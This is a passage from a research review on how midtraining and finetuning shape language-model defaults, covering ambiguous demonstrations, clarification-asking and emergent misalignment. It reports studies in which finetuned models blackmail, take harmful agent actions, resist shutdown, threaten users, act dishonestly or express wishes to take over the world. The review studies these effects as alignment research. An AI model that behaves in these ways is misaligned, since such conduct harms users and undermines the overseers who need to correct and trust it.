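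GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice in 53% of these cases with Charter midtraining and 19% without it, compared with 37% and 26% for Gemma 3 27B. All the models had learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. Much of the benefit for the other two rules came from worked examples in the documents, and the benefit shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions of the same rules.

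In a second invented setting, finetuning weakened what models had learned in midtraining. "Python 4" is a fictional programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The midtraining documents covered all its rules, but the finetuning examples left out four. The table shows how often models used those four rules on problems designed to call for them.

| Model | Before finetuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
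|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The models got better at solving Python 4 problems overall, but they increasingly worked around the missing features. A thousand solutions that never use a feature are weak evidence that good solutions don't use it, so training can erode a habit even when no example contradicts it.

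### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases

Baines and colleagues tested whether the training method matters by switching from supervised finetuning, in which a model imitates given answers, to reinforcement learning. They needed a model that could reason, so they midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B and added the resulting weight changes to Google's instruction-trained version.

After supervised finetuning on ambiguous demonstrations, the Charter model made the Charter choice 40% of the time and its control 20%, according to the full results table, though the paper's text gives a gap of 34 points. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points and both models mostly chose Coin. With written reasoning, the Charter model started with a moderate lead that shrank slightly over 256 training steps. It often reasoned about the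 Charter, sometimes in phrases found only in the midtraining documents, but then chose the cheaper crew.

The reward can't have favoured Coin directly, because both motives led to the reward in every training case. Comparing prices may have been the more reliable way for the model to find the rewarded crew.

### Repeating the cheese and email experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment of Li and colleagues on six models, as closely as the public data and code allowed. They wanted to know whether documents about affordability or American values do more when finetuning on cheese preferences follows. If T measures how strongly a model shows a value, then:

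joint effect = [T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

A positive result means that the two kinds of training reinforce each other. Of the twelve results, one for each of six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a joint effect for American values (+0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04), while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse (+0.01 and +0.20). After midtraining on the documents about American values, three of the models favoured those values more strongly without the cheese data than with it. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they make it doubtful that ambiguous finetuning reliably strengthens a midtrained value.

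The results favoured midtraining more when the researchers repeated the email-agent experiment with some of the good finetuning examples replaced by examples of the opposite behaviour. The midtrained Qwen2.5 32B took harmful actions in 6% of tests with no examples replaced and 31% with 2% replaced. Without midtraining, the rate with 2% replaced was 65%. The midtrained model did not return to its original rate of 67% until 20% of the examples were replaced, and Qwen3 32B did not return to its original rate until 80% were replaced.

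Midtraining may have held up better here than in the shipping experiment because the remaining examples unambiguously showed the desired behaviour and so counteracted the bad ones. Even so, harmful actions rose more steeply with the share of bad examples than they did in the original study.

### Persistence at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two AI companies have tested midtraining followed by training closer to what their products receive, and their results seem to conflict. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment on a model the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs face a temptation and behave well. A second was trained on as many documents in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, which combined supervised finetuning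 with reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding. None received safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies still ranked in the expected order. On seven chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour differed noticeably from the one trained on documents about bad behaviour on only two. The first scored higher on avoiding blackmail, and the second scored higher on concern for human well-being. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

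OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. How close the test questions are to the documents also seems to matter, because on the closer questions the gap survived the same training. On the more distant tests, the documents may have had little influence even before that training.

The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where their effects had lasted through supervised finetuning and then preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. That training didn't include the long reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models.

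Anthropic also reported lasting effects, two months after OpenAI did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the values it wants its models to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Before any reinforcement learning, training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%.

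Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of this research, describes a test of whether the shift persists, using four copies of a small Claude model. One copy received only general finetuning. The other three first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and then one received the general finetuning while two received carefully written conversations instead. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The copies that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better than the others throughout it.

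In that experiment, the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. The plain copy didn't catch up, but the experiment didn't test training that rewarded the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages cheating.

| Study | Training after the documents | Its relation to the documents' motive | Effect that remained |
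|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues | 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations | Neutral | Large |
| Baines and colleagues | The same, with 164 conflicting | Slightly opposed | Small for Charter, larger for Coin |
| Baines and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases | Neutral | Small |
| OpenAI | Reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and coding | Unrelated | Clear only on questions close to the documents |
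| *Alignment Pretraining* | Supervised and preference training | General assistant training | Better behaviour than after the later training alone |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on harmlessness | Same direction | Lead kept throughout |

The two companies also used different kinds of documents. Anthropic's explained the values of the model being trained and the reasons for them, while OpenAI's told stories about various AIs making single choices. A model may apply a description of its own character more widely than stories about other AIs. Anthropic's comparison also lacks a copy of the model trained on documents with the opposite message. In OpenAI's chat tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as those trained on none, so some of the lead Anthropic measured could come from training on any documents about AI behaviour.

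Baines and colleagues also cite *Constitutional midtraining* by Cho and colleagues (2026), which found benefits in several settings, though these were weaker when models had to resist pressure or conflict after supervised finetuning. This fits the general pattern that a midtrained preference lasts best when later training supports it or leaves it alone.

### Small datasets can remove what small datasets install

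Finetuning on 164 demonstrations could create a preference as easily as remove one. In Gemma 3 12B, training on 50 million tokens of Charter documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%. Training on 164 demonstrations that favoured the Charter produced the same increase in a model that had not been trained on the documents. When the model trained on the documents was given 164 demonstrations that favoured Coin, its Charter choices fell to 9%. If a few hundred examples can create a preference, a developer has to expect that a few hundred others can remove it, much as brief retraining can remove some side effects of finetuning.

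This experiment put the conflicting demonstrations in the same dataset as the ambiguous ones, so it doesn't show how easily a later round of finetuning would overturn a preference established in an earlier one. A later round might need fewer conflicting demonstrations, because no ambiguous ones would compete with them, or more, because the earlier round would already have reinforced the preference thousands of times.

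Further training might undo the improvement from AmbiBench's 272 prompts just as easily, but it would take different data. No single feature was right in all of those prompts, so a few examples that favour location over subject wouldn't contradict what the model had learned. Later training is more likely to undo the improvement if it makes examples in the prompt useless, as in Lee and colleagues' analysis, or always rewards the same feature.

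Someone could test this with little compute on a current model with downloadable weights. After finetuning on ambiguous episodes, one copy would train on unrelated text, another on prompts without examples, and a third on episodes in which location always decides the letter. Each copy's accuracy on unfamiliar features over the first eight sentences would show how much of the ability it had lost. Each copy would then train on a few dozen new episodes. If the ability came back faster than it first appeared, that would suggest the later training had suppressed it without erasing it.

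## Defaults that come from the dataset's own statistics

In AmbiBench, each feature in a pair determines the label equally often. Data from real users are rarely so balanced. If nine in ten shop owners sort their mail by whether it is a complaint, nine in ten episodes made from that mail will use that rule. Even if every label is correct, a model finetuned on those episodes will learn to default to sorting by complaint.

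### A calculation with skewed episodes

A short calculation gives the size of this effect for an ideal learner, but nobody appears to have finetuned a language model on deliberately skewed AmbiBench-style episodes.

Suppose emails vary independently in whether they are complaints (feature A) and in their language (feature B). A decides the letter in 90% of episodes and B decides it in the rest. The letters are random, as in AmbiBench. After the first labelled email, one rule based on A and one based on B remain possible, with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the A rule. The two rules give the same letter for half of all new emails. When they disagree, the best guess is the A rule's letter. Accuracy on the second email is therefore 100% in episodes where A decides the letter and 50% in episodes where B does.

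A learner that bets on A gets 95% across the skewed set, while one that treats the features as equally likely gets 75%, so training rewards the bet on A. But on a test with equal numbers of A and B episodes, both learners average 75%, and the default shows up only if the tester reports accuracy on A and B episodes separately.

With perfect labels, the default lasts only until the first email on which the rules disagree. The learner gets that email wrong if B is the right rule, but the label then shows which rule is right. Wrong labels make the default last longer. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the learner allows for this. For simplicity, suppose it also knows what each letter would mean under each rule. Each email on which the rules disagree then multiplies the odds for the rule its label fits by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The table shows the probability that B is the right rule.

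| Settling emails that fit B | Equal odds at the start | 9 to 1 for A | 99 to 1 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

At odds of 9 to 1, one settling email produces a tie and a second overturns the default. At 99 to 1, overturning it takes three. Someone who sorts by language would need to label more emails than that, because only half of all emails are settling ones and a wrong label that fits A cancels one that fits B. On average, they would need about five emails at 9 to 1 and seven or eight at 99 to 1. Real models may respond more weakly. If each settling email only doubled the odds in favor of B, a model would need four of them at 9 to 1 and seven at 99 to 1.

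The skew also means that ignoring the evidence hurts performance less. The table compares a model that always uses feature A with an ideal learner over an episode of twenty correctly labelled emails.

| Episodes decided by A | Accuracy of always using A, after the first email | Extra loss per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 14.4 bits |
| 90% | 95% | 5.0 bits |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.8 bits |

In a set of 272 prompts, 1% is about three prompts, which would probably have little effect on a model's habit of using A.

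*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves more generally that the further a task lies from the bulk of a model's pretraining tasks, the more slowly the model learns it from examples in a prompt. The paper recommends training distributions with heavier tails, which give unusual tasks more weight.

Raising A's share of a fixed number of episodes also lowers the number of B episodes, so a model might do badly on B because it expects A or because it has had less practice with B. An experiment on skew has to separate these two effects. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) does this for models that predict video by keeping a rare physical rule at 5% of the training samples while a common one made up 5%, 20% or 80%. The models then saw a video that helped show which rule applied, either cut off 0.6 seconds after the first collision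 or running for six seconds. The paper concludes that such models favour what they learned in training over what the video shows, which fits the calculation. The same design would work for language models.

### Teachers with skewed expectations

The flight-booking experiment provides some evidence on language models. The Bayesian Assistant normally starts by treating all 624 simulated users as equally likely. Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma on guesses from two assistants with other starting assumptions. One started from Gemma's own expectations, which the researchers obtained by questioning it. Gemma mostly expected users to have no preference, apart from a moderate preference for fewer stops. The other started from the opposite expectations. The simulated users themselves remained equally common.

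| Teacher's starting assumption | Gemma after one round | Gemma after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All users equally likely | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma's own expectations | 51% | 71% |
| The opposite expectations | 50% | 66% |
| No training | 37% | 37% |

A poor prior lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points by the last round, compared with a gain of 39 points from training on the best teacher. The method therefore still works with a poor prior, but less well. The loss didn't shrink over the five rounds, though it would have if the user's choices were steadily overruling a default. One reason may be that several candidate users still fit the evidence after five rounds, so a teacher's prior can still affect its last guess. The comparison leaves out the accuracy of the teachers with poor priors, so we can't tell how much of the loss Gemma copied from them.

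This only partly tests the calculation, because the teacher's guesses were skewed, not the users' preferences. The users' corrections kept exposing Gemma to preferences that the teacher hadn't expected. If 90% of users had wanted cheap flights, the corrections would have reinforced the default.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how a model's accuracy for each user varied with the distance between that user's preferences and the model's expectations. For Gemma without this finetuning, accuracy fell by about 10 points per unit of distance, on a scale that runs to about 2. Training on guesses from the assistant with even expectations removed this drop. A balanced dataset can therefore weaken a default the model already has.

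### Names and storage regions

A default is most likely to cause trouble when the user doesn't notice that the examples are ambiguous. In a scenario from Tamkin and colleagues, an employee asks text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage "buckets" for various people, and supplies two worked examples. By chance, both are for people with Japanese names, and both put the bucket in Amazon's region in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The examples fit a rule that puts every bucket in Japan, but also one that matches the region to the person's name.

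The model's choice between Japan and other regions varied with the national origin of the name. It chose other regions, typically in the US or Europe, far more often for White American names than for Greek or Indian names. One more example nearly resolved the ambiguity. After seeing a Greek name with a bucket in Japan, for instance, the model made almost no mistakes on other Greek names. But an employee would have to spot the ambiguity to add that example, and a wrong region is easy to miss in a long command. The test used only ten names from each group, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

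Text-davinci-002 acquired this default in earlier training. Tamkin and colleagues suggest finetuning on similar examples so that a model stops assuming that a name should affect the task, but they didn't test this. But in the calculation, an ideal learner that sees only training episodes in which names are irrelevant concludes that they never matter, and it would then fail a user who wants letters sorted by surname. Including some episodes in which the name decides the answer would keep the learner from ruling this out. Even if those episodes were outnumbered 99 to 1, three examples that settle whether the name matters would be enough.

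### Guessing without asking

Even when the features are balanced, every AmbiBench episode requires the model to answer X or Y. Training never rewards asking which feature the user means, so the best policy is always to guess.

Whether a model should ask a question before answering depends on the penalty for asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gives a model 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for each question. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, answering immediately scores 2p − 1 on average. Asking one question that settles the matter and then answering correctly scores 0.9, so asking is better whenever p is below 95%. For example, the model should ask at odds of 9 to 1, where a guess scores 0.8 on average, but answer at 99 to 1, where a guess scores 0.98.

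In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognize ambiguity with how often they ask about it. They gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer, they requested clarification on at most about 5% of them. They did so even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

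Su and Cardie blame training that rewards responses people rate as helpful. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the training, and their prompts asked for an answer. The recognition rates also make the models look better at recognizing ambiguity than they are, because most models called many clear questions ambiguous too.

Guessing can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people in a collaborative building task rarely asked about ambiguous references and usually acted on one reading, while language models sometimes asked. The people's guesses could lead to wasted steps and later questions, but a wasted step there probably matters less than storing a customer's data in the wrong country.

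### Training models to ask

Khebour and Krishnaswamy built their test from shopping dialogues in which a user asks a question such as "What size is that jacket?" while several jackets are in view. The model sees a list of the possible items, with their brands, prices and positions, and can ask up to three questions before it picks one. With no further training, and told only that it was a shopping assistant, Qwen2.5 7B asked no questions in 73.9% of the ambiguous episodes. It asked questions in 51.9% of the clear episodes, but these were mostly offers, such as offering to add an item to the cart.

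The researchers then finetuned the model to imitate a program that knows the right item and asks the most useful question until only that item remains.

| Training episodes | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when two or more questions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 real | 86.7% | 33% |
| 11,035 real | 97.4% | 71% |
| 11,035 real and 18,600 synthetic | 99.0% | 88% |

After only 150 episodes, the model almost always asked for clarification when an episode was ambiguous and rarely did when it was clear. This was fairly easy to learn because clear episodes list one item and ambiguous ones list several, so the length of the list was enough to tell them apart.

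Learning how many questions to ask took more data, and the real episodes were heavily skewed. Two-thirds need no question, about a quarter need exactly one, and only 162 of 11,082 need three. The researchers made synthetic episodes by shortening the item lists of real ones, until episodes needing one, two or three questions were each as common as those needing none. Accuracy on the harder episodes rose from 71% to 88%. Some of that gain may come from the amount of data, since the combined set is almost three times as large. Adding the same number of episodes in the original proportions would have separated the effects of balance and size.

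The researchers then trained the finetuned model with reinforcement learning, using only the real episodes. In one of five runs with a standard method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. Because such cases are rare, its average reward was still 0.88, compared with 0.94 before this training. This skew may have brought the default back, although a single run could also have gone wrong by chance. When they left the finetuned model unchanged and trained only a small add-on that chooses between asking and answering, the model kept asking further questions where needed in all five runs.

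The reward affects which questions a model learns to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) tested two rewards on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Models rewarded only for the information they gained asked useful questions but asked them infrequently, and a bonus for asking led to more questions that achieved less. The paper's method combines the two rewards, but it needs training data that labels each request as ambiguous or clear. An earlier method, from *Let Me Clarify* (2026), simulates the rest of the conversation and scores a question by the accuracy of the final answer.

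### People and models with vague requests

In the shopping dialogues, the model had the full list of items and the user always answered exactly. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives 14 models a harder test. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information.) A simulated user wants something specific, such as a toy excavator, but may start with a request as vague as "I need something to keep him busy". The model can talk with the user for up to 15 turns, and it succeeds if it then ranks the right task first among 15 similar ones.

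With the vaguest requests, the models succeeded 22% of the time on shopping, 28% on professional work and 32% on coding. Guessing would give about 7%. With the most concrete requests, success rose to 88% on professional work and 78% on coding, but only to 28% on shopping, where the alternatives were similar products from the same Amazon search. Longer conversations didn't guarantee better results. GPT-5.4 usually committed to a choice after one or two turns and Qwen3.5 9B after six to nine, yet their success rates were within about three points of each other in all three settings.

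Fifty people also played the assistant for five shopping products, with concrete opening requests. They found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the typical model. With so few sessions, the lead over the best model could be due to chance. When the models read the people's conversations instead of holding their own, their median success rate rose to 49.5%. The models could draw the right conclusions from good answers, but their own questions didn't get those answers.

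Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on the shopping task either by finetuning it on 500 conversations selected from several attempts or by using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for ranking the right product highly at the end.

| Measure | Untrained | Finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product, vague requests | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Right product, the five products used with people | 26.6% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
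| Confident and right, vague requests | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Confident and wrong, vague requests | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |

Both methods helped with vague requests. But on the products used with people, neither trained model did clearly better than the untrained one, so the gap to the human score of 48% stayed about the same.

When the model was confident, it was right about one time in six before reinforcement learning and almost half the time afterward. It was also confident much less often after training, and its uncertainty fell less over the course of a conversation. So the model became better at recognizing that it didn't know what the user wanted, but only slightly better at finding out.

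### Checking a set of episodes before training

A developer can find many of these defaults by counting. For the shop's mail, that means counting how often each feature decides the folder, how often the correct letter is X, and how often the deciding feature comes last in the email. The last two patterns are less obvious, but they matter when a feature is new. A new feature has no frequency in the training data, yet a model may still have learned to favour whatever comes last.

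After training, the developer can measure the default by showing the model one labelled email and then an email for which the two rules give different labels. With 400 such prompts, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

Unequal frequencies are sometimes better. If nine in ten users sort by complaint, a model that defaults to that will make fewer mistakes. Untrained Gemma was correct about 60% of the time for simulated users whose preferences matched real participants', compared with 37% across all simulated users. But the set still needs enough episodes of the rarer kind for the model to learn to switch away from the default, and 1% of a few hundred prompts is probably too few.

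Some episodes should also end before the evidence determines the rule, which hardly any AmbiBench episodes do. If a model can answer only X or Y, a balanced set of such episodes can teach it at most that both are equally likely. It can learn to ask for the missing information if the correct response is a question, followed by the user's reply and then the right letter.

These open episodes should look like the others until the evidence runs out, so that the model can't tell them apart by a shortcut like the length of the item list. The share of episodes that call for a question also needs checking, because if almost all of them do, the model may ask the shop owner whether to sort by language even after the owner has filed an English complaint with the German ones.

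## Side effects outside the training domain

A developer can count how often each feature decides the folder in a set of episodes. It is harder to predict how finetuning on those episodes will change the model's answers to prompts unrelated to sorting mail. Most evidence about such side effects comes from datasets that were not built for meta-learning. They contain single questions and answers instead of episodes, and they don't train a model to use the examples in its prompt. But they show what else finetuning on a small dataset can change, and a few hundred ambiguous episodes are also a small dataset.

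### Insecure code and old bird names

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned models on simple coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. In conversations unrelated to code, the finetuned models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah recount in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). "Emergent misalignment" has since become the general name for bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training data to unrelated conversations.

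In the most informative control, the code was still flawed, but the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. This removed the effect completely, according to the forum post *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*. Learning to write flawed code is therefore not enough to make a model misaligned, and it matters whether the assistant is betraying the user or doing what the user asked.

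In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned models on outdated names for birds. The models then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The dataset contained no harmful examples, so side effects don't require them.

Both demonstration sets are ambiguous in the same sense as the clerk and cheese examples. Every bird name fits both the rule "use old names for birds" and the rule "write as people did in the nineteenth century". These models partly learned the broader second rule, although most people would expect a model to learn the narrow one.

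The size of such effects depends a lot on how they are measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues against the usual practice of reporting a single misalignment rate. It measures eight behaviours separately and compares each finetuned model with one finetuned on matched harmless data. Models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. A single rate can also count a loss of ability as misalignment, since a damaged model gives strange answers too.

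Small features of the training data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, mostly because the good and bad responses differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. An experiment that doesn't control for length may therefore give the wrong impression of how long misalignment lasts.

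### Habits from ordinary training data

Developers also cause side effects by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced the source of several side effects in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 finetuned by the research institute Ai2. They could do this because Ai2 published the training data, including about 940,000 finetuning examples.

About 250 of these examples correct a false belief about an invention. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer is that he didn't. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 may wrongly reply that he didn't. The 250 examples fit the rule "deny false claims about inventions" and the rule "deny every claim in a question like this" equally well.

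To test whether these examples caused the error, Murray and colleagues trained new models, varying the number of these examples and the number of added examples in which the inventor was correct and the assistant answered the question. Models trained on fewer false claims or more true ones made fewer wrong denials, and all the models still rejected over 90% of false claims. The added examples work like the settling sentences that moved RoBERTa to a grammatical rule. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole set lowered the general tendency to contradict people.

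Other habits of Tülu 3 came from coincidences of wording and layout:

| In the training data | In the finished model |
|---|---|
| About 220 questions about who made Tülu 3 | It sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models |
| The word "elucidate" about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | It writes code in reply to formally worded questions that don't need any |
| A maths dataset in which 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a typesetting code, and 65% of answers use a Python tool | It uses the tool 50% more often when a problem contains LaTeX, and invents the tool's output |
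| Tasks with a fixed layout that ask for answers such as "yes" or "no" | It gives answers 70% shorter to reasoning questions in that layout, and accuracy falls by 14% |

In this group, only the invention questions have been fully tested for cause and effect. The evidence for the last two is still good, because Murray and colleagues changed how the test questions looked but not what they meant. Another model, Qwen2 7B, was hardly affected by the fixed layout. Reinforcement learning on maths problems did not remove the LaTeX habit, even though the invented results made answers worse.

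Murray and colleagues also searched for such habits in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected the statement that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Their search program kept refining its prompts to find failures, so its high success rates don't indicate how often ordinary users would encounter one. But the failures didn't depend only on exact wording, because on most of the behaviours tested, the prompts still caused errors tens of percent of the time after rephrasing.

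Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a more serious case. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misbehaviour, but it earned less because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

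Anthropic doesn't give the size of the effect or of the training data, and the two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It is also unclear how far the dishonesty spread, because a simulated shop is close to business training, and a model that learned to bluff in negotiations may be applying that skill there. The case does show that removing a side effect can reduce the skill the training was meant to teach.

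### A collection of 6,575 datasets

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues wanted enough cases to test theories of how models generalize, so they used an automated search and found thousands (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026).

The search looked for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that look ordinary but cause one of eight behaviours:

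- encouraging self-harm
- treating drinking and driving as normal
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- speaking as someone from the nineteenth century
- becoming distressed under criticism
- recommending academic careers
- siding with a more advanced civilization against humanity

One of the datasets consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress. A model finetuned on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

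The researchers finetuned Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, on each candidate dataset, then gave it 75 to 96 test prompts, most of which didn't mention the behaviour. Another model scored each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it showed the behaviour. A dataset entered the collection if its average score was above the range expected for Qwen3 without finetuning and at least three responses showed some sign of the behaviour. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed, with between 517 and 1,279 for each behaviour, and they weren't copies of one another.

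This threshold is easy to meet. Qwen3 never threatened anyone before finetuning, so a dataset could pass with three faintly threatening responses out of 96, for an average score of 0.006. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are often modest. Some also disappear when they retrain the model on the same data, as Betley and colleagues had seen with their own datasets. One cause may be luck in the original selection. The stricter judge that made the final choice scored responses the search had already collected, so any bad responses a model had produced by chance were counted again.

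The tests on other models are more convincing because they required new training and new responses. The researchers finetuned five larger or differently built models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset in the collection. They counted an effect as transferring if the behaviour rose significantly above the new model's usual rate.

| Datasets | Share that transferred to all five models |
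|---|---|
| All | 72% |
| Nineteenth-century speech | 85% |
| Drinking and driving | 55% |
| Effect predicted by the automated auditors | 84% |
| Effect predicted by none of them | 53% |

The auditors were three language models that read a dataset and picked its effect from a list. Side effects that were hard to predict transferred to other models less reliably, though they usually still transferred. Since the search used only Qwen3 1.7B, this transfer means that much of the effect must come from the data rather than from quirks of that model. However, all six models are small, and these results don't show what the same 150 examples would do to a leading commercial model or as part of a much larger training set.

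Part of the transfer may come from finetuning in general. In a sample of 64 datasets, 67% made the model more likely to resist shutdown, although only eight were found by searching for that effect. Ye and colleagues believe that finetuning made the model discuss its shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer. If so, many harmless datasets might do the same. The datasets' effects were measured against a model with no finetuning, so the results can't show how much of the change came from a dataset's content. Comparing them with the effects of matched harmless data, as in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, could help separate the effect of content from that of finetuning in general.

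### Predicting a side effect from the data

If people could spot a side effect by reading the data, developers could prevent it before training. Ye and colleagues tested this with 25 machine learning researchers and the same 64 datasets. Each participant read nine datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. One of the nine openly displayed its behaviour as an attention check, which four participants failed. The other 21 made 168 predictions.

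Most datasets cause more than one behaviour, so there are two reasonable ways to score a guess:

| A guess counts as right if it names | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| The behaviour the search aimed at | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first row makes both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol look better than they are. Someone who ignored the data and always answered "resisting shutdown" would score about 67%, more than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second row avoids this problem, and the model still does far better than people there. Its exact score means less, because it depends on which 64 datasets the researchers picked. They chose them to cover a range of difficulty, which they measured partly by whether models from the same GPT-5.6 family had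 guessed right. Larger models weren't always better at the task.

The participants had a list of eight options, but a developer has to think of the possibilities unaided. To come closer to that situation, Ye and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name four possible side effects for each dataset without a list. For 81% of the datasets, at least one of the four resembled the intended behaviour. Such predictions could help with screening, but only if the model doesn't also make them about harmless data, and four guesses per dataset could produce many false alarms.

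### Three explanations

Researchers disagree about why narrow data have broad effects, and the explanations lead to different ways of predicting them.

#### Persona selection

Marks and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, so training on an answer to a question makes the model more like the sort of person who would answer that way.

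The Bayesian formula from earlier sections describes the idea well:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(answers | malicious) / P(answers | helpful)

Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, and that a malicious programmer leaves a security flaw in nine programs out of ten, while a helpful one does so by accident in one out of ten. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds by 9, so after five of them the odds are about 6 to 1. If the user asked for the flaw, a helpful programmer would include it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds wouldn't change. This matches the control with the educational requests. A fuller calculation would include other characters who also explain the flaws, such as a careless or sarcastic programmer.

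The explanation also covers the bird names, since a person who uses nineteenth-century names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century. It also fits an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A weakness of the explanation is that one can find a character to explain almost any result afterwards. To predict a side effect, someone would have to specify which characters the model could adopt and how likely each would be to give the training answers.

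#### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalization, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they recorded the models' internal activity before finetuning, both on the training prompts and on 822 prompts from real chats, and calculated how far each chat prompt was from the training average. They then finetuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had another model score the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 100.

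Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, so models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. Before finetuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relation, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model where the relation was strongest. They also found that open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, tend to be closer to the advice datasets, which may partly explain the correlation for those datasets. It can't explain the correlation for insecure code, because open-ended prompts weren't closer to that dataset.

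To test the idea of an evil persona, they compared finetuning on insecure code with two ways of making a model behave badly through its prompt:

| Source of the bad behaviour | Average harmfulness | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| An instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

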